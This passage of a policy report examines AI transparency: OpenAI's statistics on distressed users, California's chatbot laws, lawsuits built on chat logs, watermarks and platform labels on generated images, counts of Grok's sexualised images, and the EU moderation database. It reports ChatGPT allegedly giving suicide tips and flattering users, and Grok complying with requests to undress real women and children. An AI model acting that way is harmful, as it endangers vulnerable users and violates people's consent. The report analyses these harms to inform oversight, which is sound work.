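OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such numbers a lot, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 800. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people. The company then reports about 1,500 people, or 0.15%, when the true share is 0.1%.

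An outsider could correct the figure if she knew the detector's precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it catches). The true share is the flagged share times precision divided by recall. Here that is 0.15% × 53% ÷ 80%, or about 0.1%. In its announcement, OpenAI gave neither number for its own detector and did not explain whether the published percentages already included such a correction.

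It is also unclear how many people the weekly figures add up to. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. The announcement doesn't help to narrow this range.

### What ChatGPT replied

The percentages describe the users' state of mind but don't show whether ChatGPT helped these people or made things worse, and OpenAI disclosed less about that. It estimated that after its latest update, replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often, but it did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. With more than a million people a week in such conversations, the first would leave far more substandard replies than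 the second.

OpenAI published absolute scores from tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. On suicide and self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On psychosis and mania, the scores were 92% and 27%. The 27% is probably the most revealing number in the announcement, because OpenAI had released the previous version only that August.

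OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go badly, so multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide by 1.2 million people is not a valid way to estimate how many people ChatGPT fails each week. OpenAI's standards are also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Despite these gaps, OpenAI's figures have a denominator, which the American inventory and the incident databases lack. The AI Incident Database has twelve entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm, and a reader could not have guessed from them that signs of suicidal planning might appear in over a million people's conversations each week. The two numbers measure different things, but a health official deciding whether the subject deserves attention would learn more from OpenAI's.

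### Counting without publishing conversations

A company can make such counts without showing any conversations to outsiders. It runs the detector on its own computers, has clinicians bound by confidentiality check a sample of the results, and releases only the totals.

Precision is fairly easy to check, because the clinicians need only read some of the flagged conversations, but recall is much harder. In the invented example, the detector missed 200 people among the roughly 998,500 it did not flag. Clinicians who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random would expect to find about two of them, which is too few for a reliable estimate. They could do better by concentrating on conversations that the detector almost flagged, but they would still miss cases unlike those it was built to find.

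Even without reading conversations, outside researchers or a regulator could add a good deal by having the company split the totals by age or by model snapshot, as Lighthouse Reports had Amsterdam do for parents. Splitting by snapshot would show whether a particular update made things worse. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* recommends that the companies closest to users disclose information about who those users are and how the product adapts to them. OpenAI both develops the model behind ChatGPT and is the company closest to its users, so it can't claim that someone else holds the data.

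A regulator could also require every chatbot company to use the same definitions. Otherwise, a company that defines distress broadly will look worse than one that defines it narrowly. OpenAI warned that even its own future figures may not be comparable with these because its tools will change. It could largely solve this by running the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations and publishing both results.

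### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, became law in October 2025 and requires both notices and statistics. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, and most voice-controlled speakers. The definition seems broad enough to include ChatGPT, though a company could dispute that.

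SB 243 requires an operator to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human. This would cover a bot called Jane that claims to be 20, but it probably wouldn't require anything new of a chatbot whose users all know it is artificial. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and remember that the chatbot isn't human. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

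From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office must post data from the reports online.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two companies each have a million chatbot users, and 1,500 users of each express suicidal thoughts once during the year. One company's chatbot detects 90% of these cases and issues 1,350 referrals. The other detects 10% and issues 150. A reader who sees only the referral counts would conclude that the second chatbot is safer or has happier users, when it missed 1,350 people in danger. The law also doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, so readers can't calculate referrals per user.

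The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) analysed a better draft from July 2025, which would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. The draft also required audits. The final law dropped these requirements. It still obliges operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it limits the report to the listed items, which don't include the results of that measurement.

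California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

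According to the legislative digest reproduced by CalMatters (2026), SB 1119 replaces SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder, with stricter child-safety rules. From July 2027 operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. Earlier drafts required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, who would publish an annual summary. Under the final law the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. SB 1119 appears to leave SB 243's annual report unchanged, since the only existing provision that LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists as amended is the section on notices and protocols.

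California will therefore have independent auditors examining chatbots for harm to children, which is a real improvement on trusting the companies. But the main information the public can be sure of getting is still the number of referrals.

### Chat logs as evidence

People who think a chatbot harmed them have usually had to argue from their own conversations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe thirteen complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. State attorneys general filed eight, individuals who allege that OpenAI's products harmed them filed four, and the other is a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group behind the four individual suits, had already filed a dozen others with its partners. In November, California's attorney general filed a suit in which he calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps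 News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The eight states allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, while OpenAI presented it as safe. They also allege that OpenAI set out to make users dependent, citing the flattery of some of its models, which was the problem with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI disputes the allegations. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it pointed to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and added that no system can be perfect.

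Chat logs are unusually well suited to cases in which a family claims that a chatbot encouraged suicide. The claim is about what the chatbot wrote, and the log records that along with the user's messages and the order of the exchange. A court can see whether the chatbot suggested a helpline and whether it was still doing so on the fortieth day of the conversation. The welfare claimants whom Rotterdam investigated had no comparable record, because they never saw the score used to select them.

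Company statistics can't replace disclosure by interaction. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported OpenAI's estimates alongside a family's allegation that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to take his own life. A teenager like him would be one of the 1.2 million people estimated for that week, whether ChatGPT had urged him to call for help or told him how to kill himself.

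A log can show that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, but lawyers will still argue over whether the advice caused the death. It may not identify the exact model and system prompt behind a reply, and it can't show how often the same thing happens to other users. Lawyers rightly choose the worst conversations, so even a hundred terrible logs could come from a product that helps most people who use it in a crisis.

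The states' main charge, that OpenAI misled the public about safety, depends on what the company knew as well as on what ChatGPT wrote. The complaints rely partly on whistleblowers to show what the company knew. Internal statistics could also be important evidence. If a log shows one dangerous reply, and the company's own detector had been finding thousands like it every week, the company can hardly call the reply a rare accident. Plaintiffs may be able to demand such figures in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Unless a court seals them, the public might then see information that SB 243 no longer requires operators to report.

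SB 243 also gives individuals a new reason to keep their logs. Anyone injured by an operator's violation of the law can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who asked whether she was talking to a human and got the wrong answer could have much of her evidence in the log.

### The privacy objection

People may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, which is an obvious reason not to make conversations public. Deleting names would do little to protect users. A woman who mentions her job, her town and her husband's illness has identified herself to anyone who knows her, and has disclosed his illness too. Even when a user or her family chooses to release a conversation in a lawsuit, it may contain the secrets of people who never agreed to the release.

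This rules out a public database of conversations, but it is a weak reason not to publish totals. SB 243 forbids operators to include identifiers or personal information in their annual reports, and it can still require a count of referrals. The counts that legislators removed from the July 2025 draft could have followed the same rule. User privacy doesn't seem to be a good reason for dropping them, though there may have been others, such as doubts about how well anyone can measure suicidal thoughts. Similarly, the attorney general could keep the full reports of SB 1119's audits confidential, as the law requires, and still publish a summary that includes no conversations.

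A more serious objection is that a person or software has to read the conversations to count them. People who know that a detector is scanning their messages may stop confiding in the chatbot, and possibly in anyone. The risk is greater for teenagers under SB 1119, because a message about self-harm can now lead to an alert to their parents, who may be the reason they are in trouble.

Operators need some form of detection anyway, because a chatbot can't refer a suicidal user to a helpline without recognising that she is suicidal. Once the detector has flagged a conversation, counting it exposes nothing further. Measuring the detector's recall does expose more, because people have to read conversations it didn't flag, most of them from users who gave no sign of distress. If a company asked users for permission first, those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse, and the company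 would underestimate how many people its detector misses.

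## Generated images: disclosure by output

Many people post the pictures a chatbot makes for them, though few publish their conversations with it. Outsiders can therefore study the pictures without reading anyone's private messages. Most rules on disclosing outputs require only a mark on each picture to show that software made it.

### Labels, signed metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a word or symbol that viewers can see. A social media platform can put one beside a post, or the generator can draw one into the picture. *AI Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of Snapchat, which draws a small ghost icon into the picture.

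With signed metadata, the generator writes a statement into the image file, such as which tool made the picture, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Software can then check who signed the statement and whether anyone has changed the file since. The best-known version, Content Credentials, follows specifications from an industry coalition called C2PA. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that such a record covers a file's history and does not prove that the picture shows a real event. Some companies instead use a simpler metadata field from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

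An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to the picture itself, too small for people to see but readable by a matching detector. Google's SynthID is a leading example. The watermark remains if someone deletes the metadata, but reading it requires access to the detector.

### What happened to an image from ChatGPT

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how well these marks survive. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down the street. They posted the 17 resulting files on social media and looked for labels a day later.

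The image from ChatGPT originally had Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labelled it as AI-generated, but TikTok did not. When the researchers downloaded what they could of their own posts, the platforms seemed to have stripped most of the metadata, including the Content Credentials, but the invisible watermarks were still readable. If someone saves such an image from X and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may have only the watermark to identify it as AI-generated.

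An image can also lose its marks earlier. Luma's tool added only a visible watermark, which a user can crop out, and a screenshot of any image does not keep the original metadata. A platform may also fail to check for the right mark. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), Instagram seemed in March to read the IPTC field but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it recognized only OpenAI's version of Content Credentials, not Google's.

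Platforms do not always show viewers the marks they receive. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. On Instagram, about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found were in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open.

### How often platforms apply labels

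Indicator began testing platforms in October 2025, before the EU's AI Act required generators to mark their output. It posted AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and counted the labels. It repeated the test the following spring for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

| Audit | Posts checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts, five platforms | 33% |
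| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 test images and videos, five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 test uploads, four platforms | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | 43 deepfakes in other people's posts, four platforms | 33% |

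The rise in Instagram's labeling rate from 14% to 82% probably overstates its progress. Indicator posted 105 images, all from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, while the later test used 17 files from ten tools. Indicator found that the result depended on the upload device. But Instagram did label the Google and OpenAI files in September, which suggests it had begun to read marks it ignored in March.

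The last row is the most relevant to ordinary viewers. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts through keyword searches and annotated 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 found with words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered content that could pass as genuine. Platforms had labelled 14 of the 43, about a third, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from a fifth to almost half.

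The researchers knew that every file in the test uploads came from an AI tool. They had to judge other people's posts by eye, and they counted only content with clear signs of generation. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs carried a platform's AI label. They may therefore have missed the most convincing deepfakes, and nobody knows how many of those had labels.

### What a viewer learns from a label

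A viewer who sees an AI label on fabricated war footage learns that software made or altered it, which may be all she needs to know. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite experiments in which labels reduced belief in true claims that came with AI-generated pictures, and increased belief in misleading pictures that had no label. A photographer whose real picture is labeled as AI by mistake may also have no way to contest the label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found procedures for appealing mistaken labels at only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo.

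An AI label on a picture doesn't show whether the picture harmed anyone. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, describes teenagers who posted photos of themselves on X and asked the chatbot Grok for harmless edits, such as making them look like a ballerina. Men then replied asking Grok to put the same girl in a bikini, and Grok complied. An accurate AI label would be the same on both pictures. It also wouldn't show whether images like the second were rare or made up half of everything Grok produced.

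### Counting Grok's images

Grok belongs to xAI, the company that owns X, and replies publicly when users address it in a public thread. When xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, a user could reply to a woman's photo with a request to undress her, and Grok would post the result under her post. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that this used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private, and distributing it somewhere else.

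Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

Because the images were public, several groups could count how many were sexualised:

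| Who counted | Period | Examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | At least 41% showed sexualised women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 images | 65% showed sexualised men, women or children |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | About 3% were requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled |

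Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in the pictures and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They applied the 41% to all 4.4 million images and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

The CCDH, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them were sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images in the CCDH's slightly longer period gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 that appear to show children.

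Sampling error in the first figure is small, about 30,000 images either way. It matters more for the second, which is based on a count of only 101. The total for children could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

The Times and CCDH totals differ by more than a million images, and differences in definition account for much more of this gap than chance. The Times counted only images of women and tried to be conservative. The CCDH included men and children, and treated any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

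Neither total measures how many people had their pictures altered without consent. The CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have been editing pictures of themselves.

Later accounts soon dropped that caveat. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. Its summary is accurately labelled "AI generated", but the label doesn't warn readers about the mistake. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,338 is the middle of the plausible range, and the CCDH had counted sexualised images under its own definition, not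 a legal one.

### A more careful sample

Fontana and colleagues checked what users had asked Grok for. They used ten accounts to visit the page of Grok's public replies at random times each day and save the twenty or so newest conversations. They collected about two million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526.

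The confirmed cases make up 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations whose images were still available. In 57 of these cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, the rate is 2.94%.

The uncertainty is wider than the gap between those two figures, because another 1,436 conversations had images that the researchers could no longer retrieve, perhaps because X or the users had removed the worst ones. If all 1,436 were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

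The AI model may have missed cases too. Three researchers checked its work on 200 conversations, half flagged and half unflagged, and calculated that it caught about 98% of the abusive ones. This implies that it missed roughly one case among the hundred unflagged conversations. But in the full data, unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones eighteen to one. At the same rate of one in a hundred, the model would have missed about 470 cases there, and the true figure would be 4%.

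The abuse figures for Grok's images, 65% in January and 3% by March, are not comparable because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) has better evidence of a decline. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% by 13–14 January. By then, X had limited the feature to paying users, and it soon announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

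Public posts also showed who was responsible. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases that Fontana and colleagues found. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis of posts from 7 January, found at least partial location data for 20 of the most persistent accounts, which could help police find their owners.

### What regulators did

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* lists early responses elsewhere: Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. The European Commission also opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

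Progress since then has been slow. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October that Ofcom had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. Citing Reuters, it added that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the person depicted had not consented. The Commission's case was still open in early December.

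X had already published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as the Digital Services Act requires. Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok and that one report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The public learned the scale of the problem from outsiders who looked at the images.

X gave those outsiders little help. Fontana and colleagues applied in late 2025 for official access to public data about Grok. X refused, so they used a method they admit probably broke its rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was pending in January.

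### Images that stay private

X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private when Conger and colleagues published their findings. AI Forensics, working with Wired, found that these images could be far more explicit than anything Grok would post on X. Nobody outside the company knows how many of these images exist. Researchers can test what the app will make, but they get a failure rate for their own prompts, as Gausen and colleagues did when they asked chatbots whether they were human.

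Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of one-to-one generation.

What researchers know about specialised "nudify" tools comes mostly from what the sellers advertise. Fontana and colleagues cite two studies of the tools' features and how they make money, one covering 20 websites and the other 29 apps. Other evidence comes from places where users publish the results. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Neither kind of study would include a fake picture that a teenager makes of a classmate and sends to three friends.

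CIR notes that ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards probably help, but those tools also don't automatically post their images to a public feed, so similar abuse would be much harder to see.

### Would marks have been enough?

Even if every image that Grok posted in those nine days had carried a perfect label, signature and watermark, a researcher counting the marks would have reached 4.4 million without learning how many images were sexualised. That total could serve as the denominator of a rate, but to get the numerator, someone had to look at the images, or at least at a random sample of them.

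The samples showed how many pictures existed, but only people's own accounts could show how the pictures affected them. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself on 5 January demanded its deletion and wrote that she had not given permission. Reports like hers, rather than statistics, first drew attention to the problem.

However, the researchers did rely on Grok's account, which worked much like a mark. Grok posted the images from that account, so they could collect only its images. If users had made the images in the app and posted them under their own names, the researchers would have had no list to sample from. With a watermark, X could search for every picture that carried it, whoever had posted the picture, and give researchers a random sample.

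Marks would also help people who find a single image. If a fake nude of a schoolgirl circulates in a group chat, no account name shows where it came from. If a watermark survived, it could identify the generator, and the police could then ask the company which user made the picture.

If a platform could search for Grok's watermark, it would also have a better chance of finding images that remain online and copies that users have uploaded again. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, its image remained available at its direct web address.

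This assumes that the abuser used a tool that marks its output, and a determined abuser can choose one that doesn't. It also assumes that investigators can read the marks. California has required large AI providers to offer public detectors since August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a test of thirteen companies that month. Seven appeared to have no detector. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator.

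## The EU database of content moderation decisions

When a platform removes a post in the EU, it normally has to tell the user why. It must also send a copy of the explanation, without personal data, to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. Because software makes many of these decisions, the database is probably the largest public collection of records about individual AI outputs.

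Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to send the affected user a statement of reasons whenever they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include removing a post, showing it to fewer people, stopping payments and suspending an account. Article 24(5) requires a copy of each statement to be sent to the database, but only by online platforms such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The largest platforms have filed since September 2023. All others, except micro and small enterprises, had to start on 17 February 2024, according to EUbusiness. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed record that covers a single decision and has prescribed contents.

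The European Commission counts 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the latest 180 days, or about 245 a second. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

### One record, field by field

Suppose a woman in Lisbon posts a photo of her mastectomy scar on Plaza, an invented social network, to encourage other women to get screened for cancer. Plaza's software mistakes the photo for sexual nudity and removes it within seconds. Plaza then files this record, with the fields that the European Commission's *API and Schema* prescribes:

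| Field | Required? | Plaza's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | At least one | Removal of content |
| Ground | Yes | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Rule, and why the content breaks it | Yes | "Community Guidelines"; "This content violates our guidelines" |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes | "We found a violation during our own review" |
| Category | Yes | Other violation of terms and conditions |
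| Keyword | No | Blank ("nudity" was available) |
| Type of content | Yes | Image |
| Language | No | Blank |
| Countries | Yes | All EU members |
| Dates of post and decision | Yes | 3 March 2026 for both |
| Who raised the problem | Yes | Plaza, on its own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision (fully, partially or not) | Yes | Fully |
| Plaza's code for the record | Yes | PZ-88417302 |

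From a record in the database, an outsider can learn that software found and removed an image on the day someone posted it. She can count such records to see how often Plaza does this and compare Plaza with other platforms.

Suppose a platform's software removes a photo that a woman posted. Someone reading the database record can't see the photo, because the database never includes the content, and can't tell which version of the software made the decision. If the woman appeals and the platform restores her photo, the schema has no field to record that. If the platform had instead removed a nude picture that a man posted of his former girlfriend, the record could be identical except for the code for the type of violation.

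### Stock sentences and catch-all categories

Real records are often as vague as Plaza's. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million records that the largest platforms filed between 19 and 28 November 2023. The field for facts and circumstances allows up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping filed over half of the records and used the same paragraph in 99.5% of its own. In 98.5% of its records, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed its own investigation. Facebook and Instagram used one sentence for content and another for accounts, and neither sentence gave any facts. The stock texts of these four platforms appear in about 79% of the sample. AliExpress was more specific, such as when it told one seller that he had selected the wrong brand name, but it wrote mostly in Chinese.

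Platforms based 99.8% of the decisions on their own terms of service and 0.2% on the law. This is allowed, but it defeats one of the database's official purposes, to monitor the spread of illegal content. For example, a platform that removes a death threat under its rule against harassment can leave blank the optional field for marking content as also illegal.

The categories are hard to compare too. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that eight social networks filed in the first 100 days. On five of the networks, the most common category was "scope of platform service", which covered nudity, age limits, banned goods and language requirements. Pornography had a separate category, so if one network reported more of it than another, its users might have posted more, or its staff might have put similar pictures in a different category.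 YouTube gave about 83% of its records the keyword "other" and explained that it had not finished matching its rules to the Commission's list.

X applied "synthetic media", the label for AI-generated content, to 99.8% of its early records, although its own report for roughly the same period mostly described spam, violent speech and abuse. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that X was still labelling nearly everything this way in late 2025, while TikTok never used the label. Someone using the label to search for AI-generated content would therefore get almost everything X filed and nothing from TikTok.

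### Two accounts of the same decisions

Platforms must also publish reports that give totals for their moderation. The 2026 study compared the eight networks' reports for the second half of 2025 with the 630 million records they filed in the same months. For decisions that a platform took on its own initiative under its own terms, the two sources should agree:

| Platform | Records in the database | Decisions in its own report |
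|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

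Overall, the reports contain about 169 million more decisions than the database. X is missing from the middle column because it files records only about illegal content. Its report shows more moderation than its database records indicate. The database has one record for every 300 X users and two for every Pinterest user, so a reader who relied on it would conclude that X hardly moderates at all. Trujillo and colleagues rated X's records the worst of the eight and its report among the best, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the records and the report.

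The two sources also differ on automation. In the first 100 days, X marked no decision in the database as automated, although it claimed to have made every one on the day the content appeared. In its report, X attributed 74% of its actions against accounts to automation. Facebook reported removing 94% of the offending content automatically, but marked none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may have chosen "partially" because people check the software's accuracy. They disagree with that choice because nobody is involved when the software removes a post. TikTok marked 95% of its removals as automated in the database but only 45% in its report, though the periods only partly overlap.

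Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million records in the second half of 2025, about 6% of what the database now receives in six months, so reclassifying all of them would raise the 43% on the Commission's home page to 49% at most. But they filed 38% of the records from the eight social networks, so any estimate of how much social media moderation is done by software alone depends heavily on what Meta means by "partially".

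### What outsiders did learn

Despite these faults, the database has revealed moderation that was previously hard to see. Researchers had mostly studied social media, but the many records from Google Shopping and Amazon showed how much moderation happens in online shops. The records also cover restrictions that users may never notice. For example, by the percentages Kaushal and colleagues give, platforms barred about five million videos from recommendation in the "For You" feed during those ten days.

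Some patterns look genuine. LinkedIn recorded fewer decisions at weekends, which makes sense for a business network that reported that people made most of its decisions. Other patterns can't be explained from the database alone. Facebook filed almost ten times as many records as Instagram in the first 100 days, despite having the same number of users. No social network recorded any restrictions on payments, although YouTube is well known for cutting off creators' advertising income.

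Readers can also easily draw false conclusions. Pinterest's records per day rose by about half, which is notable, but the 2026 study reports a more striking rise in records per user, from about 0.5 in the early data to 2. That rise is larger because the first figure covers 100 days and the second covers six months, and because the later count of users is a third lower.

Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, analysed a much larger set of 3.52 billion records from major social networks over twenty months. They studied how severe restrictions are, what platforms classify as illegal and how fast they act. They concluded that the database falls short of its three objectives of transparency, scrutiny of decisions and monitoring of illegal content. They think its design would prevent it from meeting these objectives even if platforms filed good records, and they recommend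 reconsidering the objectives.

### The 2025 revision, and enforcement

The Commission revised the schema on 1 July 2025. It added categories such as cyber violence and keywords for deepfakes, including sexual deepfakes of children. It also removed the separate category for pornography and renamed "scope of platform service" as "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is now the most common category in the database. A platform that removes a nude picture can still choose the keyword "nudity" or "adult sexual material", but keywords are optional, and platforms tend to leave optional fields blank, much as American agencies do in their inventory.

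The Commission also did not add a content type for accounts, so more than 75% of Meta's records in late 2025 have the type "other", with a note that the target was an account.

The most useful change is a common template for the platforms' reports, which must now use the same categories as the database. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (March 2026) promoted the template as a way to check the reports against the database at scale. The comparison above, an early result, showed that the sources still conflict, but researchers can now find such conflicts with a program instead of copying figures from reports by hand.

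So far, there is little sign that the records have led to enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its moderation, while X was filing its implausible records, but neither study by Trujillo and colleagues shows that the records prompted the case. Germany's regulator opened proceedings against eBay in January 2026 and later identified breaches, including in eBay's statements of reasons. The regulator had acted on user complaints, its own investigations and evidence from the French consumer authority.

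Complaints seem to reveal problems better than the database does. The German regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Digital Services Act in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*, and inadequate reasons for suspending accounts were among the main grievances. The woman in Lisbon knows what her photo showed, so she can see at once that "this content violates our guidelines" doesn't explain the decision.

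### Where the noise comes from

Volume is the most obvious source of noise. In Kaushal and colleagues' sample, about 25 million records concerned promotional text on product photos in Google Shopping. The database's files took up 4.1 terabytes by October 2024, according to *DSA Transparency database tools*, the European Commission's guide to its free software for analysing them. But the software can condense them into a summary of about one gigabyte, and a reader interested in political speech can filter out Google Shopping.

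Volume is a greater obstacle for people who need individual records but can't program. After 180 days, records drop out of the search page and remain only in the bulk files. The Commission keeps these files online for 18 months according to its FAQ, but for five years according to its *Explore Data Overview*. Still, the volume of records causes little loss of information. A random 1% sample of the latest 180 days would contain 38 million records, and they would be just as hard to interpret.

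Vague fields cause more problems, because nobody can recover facts the platform never recorded. Researchers have tried to match records to platforms' written rules with language models, most recently in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). A model might infer that Plaza probably applied its nudity rule, but not that the photo showed a scar. The remedy is a stricter schema rather than a different unit of disclosure. Trujillo and colleagues propose making the keywords mandatory, separating accounts from content and defining the levels of automation.

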